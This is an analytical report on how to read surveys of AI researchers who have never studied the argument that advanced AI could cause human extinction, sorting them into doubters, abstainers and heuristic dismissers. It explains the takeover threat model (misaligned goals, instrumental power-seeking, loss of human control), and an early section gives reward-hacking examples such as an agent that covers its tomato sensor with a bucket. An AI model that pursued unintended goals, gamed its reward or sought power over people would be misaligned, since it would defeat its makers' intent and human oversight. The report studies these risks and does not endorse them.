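# Researchers who have not examined the case for AI catastrophe: doubters, abstainers or reasonable dismissers?

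## The argument, the people who have not studied it, and three ways to count them

Since about 2014, AI researchers, philosophers and, more recently, governments have argued over whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Many people who work in AI have stayed out of the debate. Someone who trains models to read chest X-rays or steer warehouse robots probably knows about the dispute without having studied the worried side's reasons. Non-engagement here means not having studied those reasons, whether from lack of time, lack of interest or a decision that the material was not worth reading.

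Other people count these researchers anyway, usually by citing "most AI experts are not worried" as a reason for everyone else to relax. Whether it is a reason depends on what a researcher who has never examined the case for AI catastrophe means when she says she is not worried. She may disagree with the case, have no view of it, or have judged it quickly by a rule of thumb that has worked for her before.

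### The catastrophe argument

The catastrophe argument, as this report calls it, is that AI systems much more capable than people could pursue goals their makers did not intend, and could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. The best-known book on it is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes his summary: "a plausible default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe."

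Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, later broke the case into six premises with a deadline of 2070, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives each of them a label. With the first two merged, and in plainer words, they run like this:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans on their own and are powerful enough to matter on a world scale, and there will be strong incentives to build them.
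2. Building such a system with the goals its makers intended will be much harder than building one that merely looks good enough to use.
3. Some of the systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
4. This will go far enough that humanity as a whole loses control.
5. That loss would be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

Thorstad recounts several small-scale precedents for the second premise. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in an environment full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. The designers rewarded the wrong thing in the tomato case, whereas in the chest case the reward was reasonable but the agent learned a goal that fitted its training and diverged from the intended one in a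 new environment.

The third premise sounds the most like a film plot, so it needs more explanation. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a good planner with almost any goal has a reason to seek them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI managing a company's supply chain, which might gather resources and keep its options open simply because that makes the supply chain efficient, even if it does not "want" power in any human sense.

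People who make the argument aloud tend to shorten it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers on AI risk say into chains of steps, and finds 14 chains, from 12 speakers, that go from unintended goals through resource-gathering to human extinction. Another six chains skip most of the detail about goals and argue that people cannot control or bargain with something far more intelligent than they are. A researcher who has heard the argument may have heard only that short version.

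### How researchers' opinions became part of the dispute

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander described the argument's early reception. He recalled that in 2007 the standard reply was that only cranks on the internet believed it. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said publicly that they were concerned, the reply became that none of them were AI researchers. Popular Science reported that genuine AI researchers were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". Fusion ran a piece on Andrew Ng, a researcher at Stanford and Baidu, in which the reader could "practically hear him facepalming". The writer Ramez Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought and, according to Alexander, quoted the same few sceptics as everyone else.

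Alexander answered with a list of his own. To qualify, a person had to be either a full professor at a good university with highly cited papers or a well-respected industry scientist. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk or about a near-term "singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence. He named ten contemporary researchers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He added Alan Turing and I. J. Good from an earlier generation.

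Alexander's list refutes the claim that no real researcher took the matter seriously. It cannot show how many did, because he chose people for their opinions. It also includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was not worried and looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. Alexander thought the worried researchers and the sceptics were closer than the press suggested. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI lab and the most vocal sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought and precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, had said the stakes justified effort even if the chance was small.

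Near the end of the post, Alexander wrote that he saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions understood the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too fast for anyone to react, or knew the technical work at all. One expert had dismissed the risk by saying that smart computers won't create their own goals. Alexander complained that anyone who had read Bostrom would know that this was exactly the problem. So by 2015 people were already disputing how much weight to give experts who had not read the arguments, and they soon had survey results to dispute as well, from a 2016 poll of fellows of the AAAI, a leading learned society for AI.

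In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* changed who appeared to be on each side. Its one sentence puts mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Horvitz also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The organisers said they acted partly because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Years earlier, Russell had reported that senior colleagues who had never shown any concern in public were telling him privately that the issue was serious, so some researchers who stay silent are worried.

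By late 2026 the subject is hard to avoid. In July, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories this time include the chief scientist of Meta AI. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows the post at 24.1 million views. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry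 should slow down, according to Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Academics outside the companies have also taken up the question. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, maintains that nobody has clear frameworks for thinking about what happens when AI systems design their own successors.

Almost all AI researchers must by now have come across the argument for AI catastrophe, but many may never have studied it.

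### Three readings of one researcher

Ruth is a hypothetical researcher who is good at shrinking speech-recognition models to fit inside hearing aids. She has seen the headlines about Coxon but has never read Bostrom, Carlsmith or any reply to them. When a survey asks whether she is worried that AI will cause human extinction, she ticks "no".

On one reading, Ruth is a doubter, meaning she thinks the argument is wrong or the risk negligible. She can think this without having read the literature, perhaps because she has spent years watching models fail at anything like planning and thinks the first premise is fantasy. Others, like Thorstad, doubt the argument after long study. He accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this establishes what the argument needs. He points out that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

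Ruth may instead be an abstainer, someone who has no view on the argument or deliberately withholds one. In that case, she hasn't judged the risk of extinction by AI to be low. She is unworried about it in the same way that she is unworried about the Portuguese pension system, and she chose the survey answer that matched how she felt that morning.

The remaining possibility is a heuristic dismissal, in which Ruth rejected the claim by a general rule of thumb without examining the reasons for it. Her rule might be that people have always predicted the end of the world, or that the loudest voices are selling something. The AI researcher David Krueger once compiled a list of such rules. Unlike doubt, which rests on something Ruth knows about AI, a heuristic dismissal rests on something she knows about claims of this type. Such knowledge can support a sound judgment, as when a physicist throws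 away an unread manuscript on perpetual motion.

Ruth belongs to a hypothetical group of 100 experts. Eight have studied the argument and are worried, 12 have studied it and are not, and 80, including Ruth, have not studied it and are not worried. "Most experts are not worried" is true whatever the 80 think of the argument. If they are doubters, 92 of the 100 think the argument fails, which is how a newspaper reader would understand the sentence. If they are abstainers, only 20 have a view, with 12 unworried and 8 worried, and it would be more accurate to say "most experts have not formed an opinion". If they are dismissers, the accurate version is "most experts think this sounds like the sort of claim that turns out false", and the next question is how good they are at spotting such claims.

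One survey shows how easily the sentences are confused. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and sorted by hand 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, alignment and control in 4.0%, and existential risk in 3.4%. Only 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them. Karanam's write-up, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not", though Karanam adds that the 3% figure is not the full story. A researcher who answers "misinformation" has named her top worry but given no opinion on extinction.

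*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two findings need not conflict, since a person can want a slowdown while worrying most about something other than extinction.

Public scepticism needs the same sorting. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, expresses a common view. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call it the "Distraction Argument", one of three they examine in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. Taken alone, it is a claim about where attention should go, so someone could accept it without having an opinion on any of the five premises. Swoboda and colleagues also observe that scepticism, despite its media coverage,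 has had "limited rigorous treatment" in academic literature, so only some of the doubters one hears from have set out their reasons in full.

### What a "no" is worth

Suppose there is an old carton of milk in the fridge, and you think there is a one in five chance that it has gone off, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is good. Your housemate calls out, "It's fine."

If he has just sniffed it, he would say "fine" nine times in ten when the milk is good and one time in ten when it is off. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 9. The rule for changing your mind is

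new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so the odds go from 4 to 1 up to 36 to 1, and the chance of sour milk falls below 3%.

Perhaps he only looked at the date on the carton. Milk can turn before its date, so he would say "fine" 90% of the time when the milk is good and 45% of the time when it is bad. The ratio is 2, the odds that the milk is good become 8 to 1, and the chance that it is sour is about 11%. Or perhaps he never opened the fridge and says "fine" 90% of the time to any question about food. Then the ratio is 1, and the chance of sour milk stays at 20%.

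He used the same words each time, but knowing how he reached his answer changed how much weight it deserved. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well people have judged a question. The smell of the milk, by contrast, is evidence about the question itself. The fact that Ruth has not read the catastrophe argument is higher-order evidence. It has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but it does bear on how far her "no" should move anyone. If her "no" grew out of real knowledge of what models can do, it is like his answer after sniffing the milk. If she used a rule of thumb, it is like his answer after checking the date on the carton, and if she ticked a box at random, it is like his answer when he never opened the fridge.

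You can learn a housemate's habits by living with him, but there are no past AI catastrophes against which to check AI researchers' judgment, so any ratio for Ruth will be rough. The test also applies to people who are worried about catastrophe. A professor who signed the 2023 statement because Hinton had signed it had not examined the case either.

### Who needs the answer

Officials hear both how many researchers are worried about AI catastrophe and how many are not, so they need to know whether the unworried ones have studied the argument. *Pacing the Frontier* calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Trump administration's position is that the country cannot pause because China won't. *Most Americans think artificial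 intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten US adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. If an adviser then tells an official that most AI researchers are not worried, this could mean that the field has weighed the argument and rejected it, which would make the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* a dissenting minority, or that most of the field has never weighed it.

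For a journalist, the problem is mostly one of wording. The survey of 4,000 supports the headline "Few AI researchers name extinction as their top worry" but not "AI researchers are not concerned about extinction", which is the version people repeat.

A private person trying to form a view has the hardest job, because she probably cannot judge the five premises unaided and has to rely on other people's judgment. If she counts 80 abstainers as 80 people who studied the argument and rejected it, she will be far too sure that there is nothing to worry about. She can also go wrong by dismissing the opinion of every specialist who has not done the reading, since some of them had good reasons not to do it.

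## Find out what the researcher has heard and said

Ruth's "no" could come from a doubter, an abstainer or someone who dismissed the claim by a rule of thumb. Five minutes of conversation would probably settle which, but usually all we have is her row in a survey's spreadsheet. Knowing what you would ask her still helps, because you can then see which questions the survey left out.

### Seven reasons for having nothing to say

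It is best to start by asking the researcher why some people think advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and to let her answer without help. If you explain the argument first, you can no longer find out whether she had heard it, and she will start forming an opinion while you talk. Her answer will suggest which of the other questions to ask.

| Her situation | Question that brings it out | What she might say | How to count her |
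|---|---|---|---|
| Never heard the argument | "Why do some people think AI could wipe us out?" | "Do they?" | Abstainer |
| Knows a headline or film version | The same question | "The robots wake up and decide they hate us." | Doubter about the film, abstainer about the argument |
| Screened it out | "What made you stop reading?" | "It sounded like every other doomsday prediction." | Heuristic dismissal |
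| Read it and thought it not worth a reply | "Which step fails?" | "The third. Useful isn't the same as irresistible." | Doubter |
| Rejects the question as framed | "How would you rewrite the question?" | "Don't make me assume the thing gets built." | Unknown until she answers her own version |
| Leaves it to others | "Whose judgment do you go by?" | "There's a safety group upstairs." | Same view as the group upstairs, but not as an extra vote |
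| Keeps quiet for professional reasons | "Would you answer differently if nobody could trace it to you?" | "Off the record? Yes." | Whatever she says off the record |

Researchers who know only the film version are the easiest to miscount. The catastrophe argument doesn't involve a machine becoming conscious or hating anyone, so Ruth can be right that the film is silly and sincerely but wrongly believe that she has rejected the argument. You could give her a one-page summary and ask again, but you would be recording a new opinion and still wouldn't know how well founded her old one was.

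A researcher who stopped reading because of how the claim sounded used a screening rule, a quick test for choosing which claims to read carefully. Busy people all use several such rules. Hers may or may not have been a good one, but at least you know which rule to examine.

A researcher who can name the step where she thinks the argument fails does not belong among those who haven't examined it. She studied the argument and thought the flaw too obvious to write up. Because she published nothing, she looks like a colleague who never read the argument, and anyone who counts published rebuttals will miss her. The sceptical side may therefore have more informed support than its small literature suggests.

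Researchers can hide their opinion of AI catastrophe out of professional caution, whether they are worried or dismissive. Russell's senior colleagues told him in private that they were worried. A researcher whose chief executive gives speeches about extinction could just as easily keep her scorn to herself.

### Having no opinion and being undecided

Two of Ruth's colleagues might both say "I don't have a view on that" but be in different states of mind. In *Suspended Judgment*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2013) separates disbelief, which is believing that a claim is false, from two other states that people tend to confuse with each other. One is plain non-belief, in which a person believes neither the claim nor its opposite. The other is suspended judgment, or agnosticism.

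Friedman points out that cavemen had not suspended judgment about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson. They had no beliefs about it, but only because they could not have understood the question. Being able to understand a question and having no belief about it is still not enough for suspending judgment. You can easily understand the claim that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but until a moment ago you had no attitude to it, so you were not undecided about it.

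One might reply that suspending judgment is non-belief plus having thought about the matter. Friedman answers with two readers who consider whether her mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. Reader A sees at once that she has no evidence and settles on not knowing. Reader B starts working it out from what he knows of the family, but then the plumber calls over to fix the shower and he drops the question. Both have considered it and neither has a belief, yet only A is agnostic. (Women could not serve on juries in Quebec in 1970, so B might have got there.)

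Friedman concludes that suspending judgment requires its own attitude, a kind of settled indecision. A person can suspend judgment while leaning one way. Philosophers still disagree about what sort of attitude it is. McGrath, in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, answers "No, not Really". The difference between A and B is enough for sorting researchers.

Two researchers can both count as abstainers but provide different amounts of evidence. Suppose one of Ruth's colleagues spent a weekend on Carlsmith's premises and couldn't decide. A competent person has looked and found neither a fatal flaw nor a proof, which should bother anyone who is certain either way. Suppose another colleague stopped ten pages into Bostrom because of a grant deadline. He would have stopped whether or not the argument was good, so his lack of a view has a likelihood ratio of 1. We can distinguish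 them by asking whether they examined the case and couldn't decide, or never got round to examining it. Most busy people are presumably in the second group.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Surveys rarely have an option for people who were interrupted before they could consider the question. Someone with no view must either skip the question or give an answer anyway, and political scientists have long known that many people give one.

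*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the early work. Philip Converse studied a group of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Individuals often switched sides, but the totals hardly changed. Converse proposed that, on a given issue, people either had a fixed opinion or picked an answer at random. If so, anyone who switched between 1956 and 1958 was picking at random, and their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. Converse called the random answers "non-attitudes", and his interpretation implied that, in the extreme case, 80% of people had no real position.

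Other researchers reanalysed the same data and argued that people had stable opinions which the vaguely worded questions failed to capture. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* still describes the cause of the instability as an open question.

George Bishop's team at the University of Cincinnati avoided the problem by asking people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. A third of them gave a firm opinion, as the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) recounts. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked about two real pieces of legislation so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them, and according to Smith, between 26% and 31% of a national sample took a side.

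These people had reasons for their answers. When Schuman and Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation, many respondents seem to have supported it because they opposed inflation and thought the act sounded like a measure against it. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, came to the same conclusion in Britain, where people guessed what an invented bill was about and then answered according to their politics. Ruth could easily do the same with a question about AI and extinction, guessing what it means from the words and whatever films she has seen, and then honestly answering the question as she understands it.

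Sturgis and Smith also looked at who invents opinions. People who described themselves as interested in politics did it more, probably because they felt they ought to have a view. People who knew more about politics did it less, though this effect was weaker. AI researchers must feel strongly that they ought to have a view on AI, since it is awkward for a professor of machine learning to admit to having no opinion on whether machine learning will kill everyone. But she also knows a great deal about AI, whereas nobody in Cincinnati knew anything about the Public Affairs Act, so her answer may draw on that knowledge even if she came up with it on the spot. Bishop's one third is therefore not an estimate of how many AI researchers invent their opinions.

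Interviewers can easily reduce such answers by offering a "no opinion" option. When they did so before asking about the made-up or obscure laws, the share of people taking a side fell from about a third to about one in ten. The British figures of 15% and 11% for two invented bills came from questions without that option, but people could answer "neither support nor oppose", which probably had some of the same effect. The option also matters for real subjects. In an experiment Smith cites, interviewers asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and 4.7% said "don't know" when the interviewer did not mention that answer, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer offered it.

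Even a "don't know" needs a follow-up question. In a survey on wind energy, 45.2% of the people who gave that answer were torn between the alternatives, so they had thought about the matter. Smith says that some people also answer "don't know" to hide an unpopular opinion.

### Eighty fellows and a question about dates

The 2016 poll of AAAI fellows became a standard citation for the claim that experts are not worried. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the society send 193 of its fellows a single question. They were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) lists the percentage who gave each answer, from which the number of people can be calculated.

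| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni wrote this up in MIT Technology Review, with a subtitle saying that few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". He inferred the fellows' views on danger from the dates they gave, treating anything more than 25 years off as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of them as unworried.

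Stuart Russell, one of the 54, had answered "more than 25 years" and then found his answer used to support a headline he thought plainly false. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Dafoe object that Etzioni never asked anybody about a threat. Bostrom himself thought the experts gave too little weight to human-level AI arriving late, so Etzioni's reasoning would imply that he wasn't worried either. Dafoe and Russell add that the same data would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", and that nobody ignores climate change just because the worst of it is more than 25 years away.

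Dafoe and Russell cite a survey by Bostrom as the better evidence. He polled the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Bostrom did at least ask about harm, but "on balance bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction, so the 15% is not a probability of catastrophe.

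Etzioni replied that November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that his article had supplied data, and that he and his critics agreed claims about AI risk should rest on data. He did not address the point that his data were about something else.

The poll does show some real doubt. Twenty fellows said that superintelligence will never arrive, which gives them a reason to reject most versions of the catastrophe argument without reading any. The other big group answered "more than 25 years", which doesn't show whether they doubted the argument, because that answer would cover both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 and worried about it and one who expected it in 2900.

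### Naming one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues did ask about worry, which is where their 3.4% for existential risk comes from. In June and July 2024, they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" If you asked homeowners the same question about their house, they would mention damp, the boiler and the mortgage. Hardly anyone would say fire, though nearly all of them have fire insurance. A question about the top worry ranks worries without measuring how big they are, so even a researcher who puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% can truthfully answer "misinformation".

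The 3.4% also slightly undercounts people whose top worry resembles the catastrophe argument. O'Donovan and colleagues allowed each answer up to three labels, and "alignment and control" was a separate one, at 4.0%. One respondent given that label worries about high-stakes decisions made with AI "without knowing that is aligned with our interests". This is close to the argument's second premise, that it is difficult to give a system the goals its makers intended, though it isn't a worry about extinction. A further 1.0% came under "disempowerment", where the sample respondent expects humans to lose power as AI systems become more capable and general. If no answer carried two of these labels, the three together make 8.4%. That is still a small minority, so O'Donovan and colleagues are right that extinction does not dominate researchers' concerns.

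One outright doubter appears in the table under "malicious use". This respondent was not worried about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and illustrated the idea with HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and the *Terminator* films. The films may have been shorthand for an argument the respondent knew well, or the only version of it the respondent had heard, and an interviewer could have asked which.

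O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately chose an open question. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked for predictions, such as the probability of human extinction. In their view, this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides how uncertain they are and how much they differ, and gives them no room to describe risk in their own terms. The work on invented opinions supports them. A researcher who has never thought about extinction is unlikely to bring it up unprompted, but will probably give a percentage if asked for one. But the answers to an open question don't show what most of the people who wrote about something else think of extinction.

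The paper nevertheless infers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Other answers in the same survey make that doubtful. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey did not define, is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed.

The survey has better evidence of doubt than the 3%. Among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. So some of the researchers who left extinction out probably did so because they reject the argument's first premise. Also, 87% of the whole sample thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. That is a general attitude with no mention of extinction, but they did express it.

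All these results come from the researchers who answered. The team wrote to 99,516 researchers and used 4,260 replies. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, the share who started the questionnaire. Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, puts the rate at 4% in *FAQ*, which matches the share whose answers the team used. On either figure, more than nine in ten did not take part, and one can't assume this was because they found the subject unimportant.

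### People who turned a survey down

Grace's own 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. When asked directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, half the respondents said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two well-known people who did not take part and one who regretted taking part.

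Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that for some, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 20% chance that they would be catastrophic if they did. He puts the overall risk at 0.2%, but if he has to assume that the machines will exist, he will answer 20%.

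Dietterich liked some of the questions. He wanted researchers to get funding for a careful study of each risk, and he doubted that most people who answer such surveys do any careful analysis. His refusal is therefore a judgment on the survey. To learn what he thinks of the catastrophe argument, you would have to ask him in terms he accepts.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also got an invitation. She told Scientific American that she doesn't usually answer strangers who e-mail her with requests for extra work. She also had criticisms, including that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. But her reason for not replying would apply to a survey on any subject, so her absence from the results isn't evidence of what she thinks about extinction.

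Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it dwells on "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that this distracts from more urgent problems. The missing mechanism is a fair objection to the question, but not to the catastrophe argument, which does propose one. Still, "baseless" suggests that van Erven would doubt that mechanism too. He sounds like a doubter. His answers are presumably still among the 2,778, but percentages alone could not show why he distrusted the survey.

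Grace replied that there should be at least one survey of how many AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. In the FAQ she adds that policymakers are already relying on guesses about the future, so they may as well hear the guesses of people who know the field.

She also has some evidence about why people stay away. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most of those who ignored it can't have been objecting to questions about extinction. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of the non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, and Grace suspects the true share is lower. If she is right, Dietterich is unusual among the 17,000 or so who didn't take part, and most of the others, like Mitchell, had too much email.

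## Check whether people who have thought less answer differently

If most researchers who have never studied the catastrophe argument are doubters, they should put the chance of catastrophe near zero when asked for a number. We can check this against Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers and a much smaller one by Severin Field. Both recorded what respondents believed and how much they knew or had thought about the subject.

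### Four questions about catastrophe

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and sent at least four reminders, and 15% of the people they contacted took part. Each respondent got two questions touching on catastrophe.

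Everyone got the same long-run question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other question came in three versions, and each person saw one at random. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 100-year version asked for the probability of this happening within 100 years. The control version asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, which makes it the closest of the four questions to the catastrophe argument.

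| Question | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Long-run, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so any doubters must be among the other 42%.

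### People who had barely thought about it

Grace's team also asked respondents how much they had already thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each of the five answers came with an example. "Very little" meant "I can't remember thinking about this", "a little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, and "a moderate amount" meant that they read something about it now and again. "A lot" meant that they had thought enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" meant that they had a particular interest in the subject.

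Grace then looked only at the respondents on the bottom two steps, who are the nearest thing we have to a large group of people like Ruth. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace was answering critics who suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take the survey and had pushed the numbers up.

The top two steps are less useful. A researcher could have thought "a lot" about smarter-than-human machines by worrying about jobs, without encountering the catastrophe argument. The high-thought group therefore includes some people who haven't engaged with the argument, while the low-thought group consists mostly of such people. Comparing the two groups will probably understate any difference that studying the argument makes.

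### Two figures in the wrong order

A table in an appendix to the same paper seems to contradict Grace. According to the table, 34% of the low-thought group and 71% of the high-thought group gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. For extremely good outcomes, the low-thought group's figure is higher, at 68% compared with 41%.

These numbers can't be right. If 71% of the high-thought group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of more than 10%, the group's median would have to be above 10%, but it is 5% in the next table of the appendix. The totals don't work either. With 1,113 people in the high-thought group and 621 in the low-thought group, the percentages imply that about 1,000 people in those two groups gave 10% or more. The whole survey had only 20 or 30 more people who did, and they would have to account for everyone who gave that answer among the 970 or so respondents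 in between.

The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two figures for the high-thought group, and that "more than 10%" should read "at least 10%". With those changes, the figures are consistent, and the figure for the people in between is about 37%.

| | Low-thought group | High-thought group |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% on "extremely good" | 68% | 71% (printed as 41%) |
| At least 10% on "extremely bad" | 34% | 41% (printed as 71%) |
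| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Median for extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 9% |

The mistake is in both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 journal version. Grace's team also describe the pattern in words, so readers have had good reason to believe it. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could settle the matter in an afternoon.

In the corrected figures, people who had thought more were slightly more worried, and Grace's statement about the group that had thought little is also true. Presumably so many people answer exactly 5% that the overall median can stay there while the share of higher answers changes. About 210 people who had barely thought about the subject still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

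### How much a 5% can mean

Before concluding that non-engaged researchers believe in a 5% risk, it is worth seeing how easily the wording moves the number.

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the event in the control version cannot be more probable than the one in the basic version. Yet the control version's median was twice as high. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) lists the same two medians for the 2022 survey, so this was probably not a fluke. Researchers' answers were inconsistent as a group, though no individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version.

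The long-run question has the opposite problem. Respondents had to assume that the powerful machines would exist, which should raise the risk, but their mean answer was 9%, compared with 16% for the basic version. Perhaps people give each outcome less when they have to divide 100% among five, or perhaps some respondents counted disempowerment as "on balance bad".

Grace's team also asked people to rate eleven worries separately, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals were set incorrectly. More than 30% of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern, whereas fewer than 10% of O'Donovan's respondents named anything like it as their top worry.

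A yes-or-no question can hide the fact that a respondent puts the risk at 5%. In 2022 Julian Michael's team asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might well disagree that it is "plausible", so Ruth could tick "no" in one survey and write "5%" in another without changing her mind.

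In the most extreme example, Ezra Karger's team asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some of the graduates first saw the odds of a few rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other graduates'. A difference of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

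Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean something so tiny. Someone whose true guess was one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would say 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny numbers too. As far as she knows, only Karger's team has observed the effect.

This is a good defence of people who have a guess to report, but a researcher who can't remember thinking about the subject may not have one. 5% is a natural answer for someone who means "unlikely, but I wouldn't swear to it". On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the long-run question was compulsory. Some of the low-thought group's numbers must be the kind of opinion that Bishop collected about the Public Affairs Act. It would help to use Converse's method and ask the same people again a year later, to see whether those who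 hadn't thought about the subject stick to their answers.

The low-thought group's 5% is decent evidence that most of them were not confident doubters in 2023, but poor evidence that they had judged the risk to be 5%. A confident doubter could simply have written 0. Most of the group seem better described as "abstainers, leaning towards no" than as "doubters" or "worried".

### What else they said

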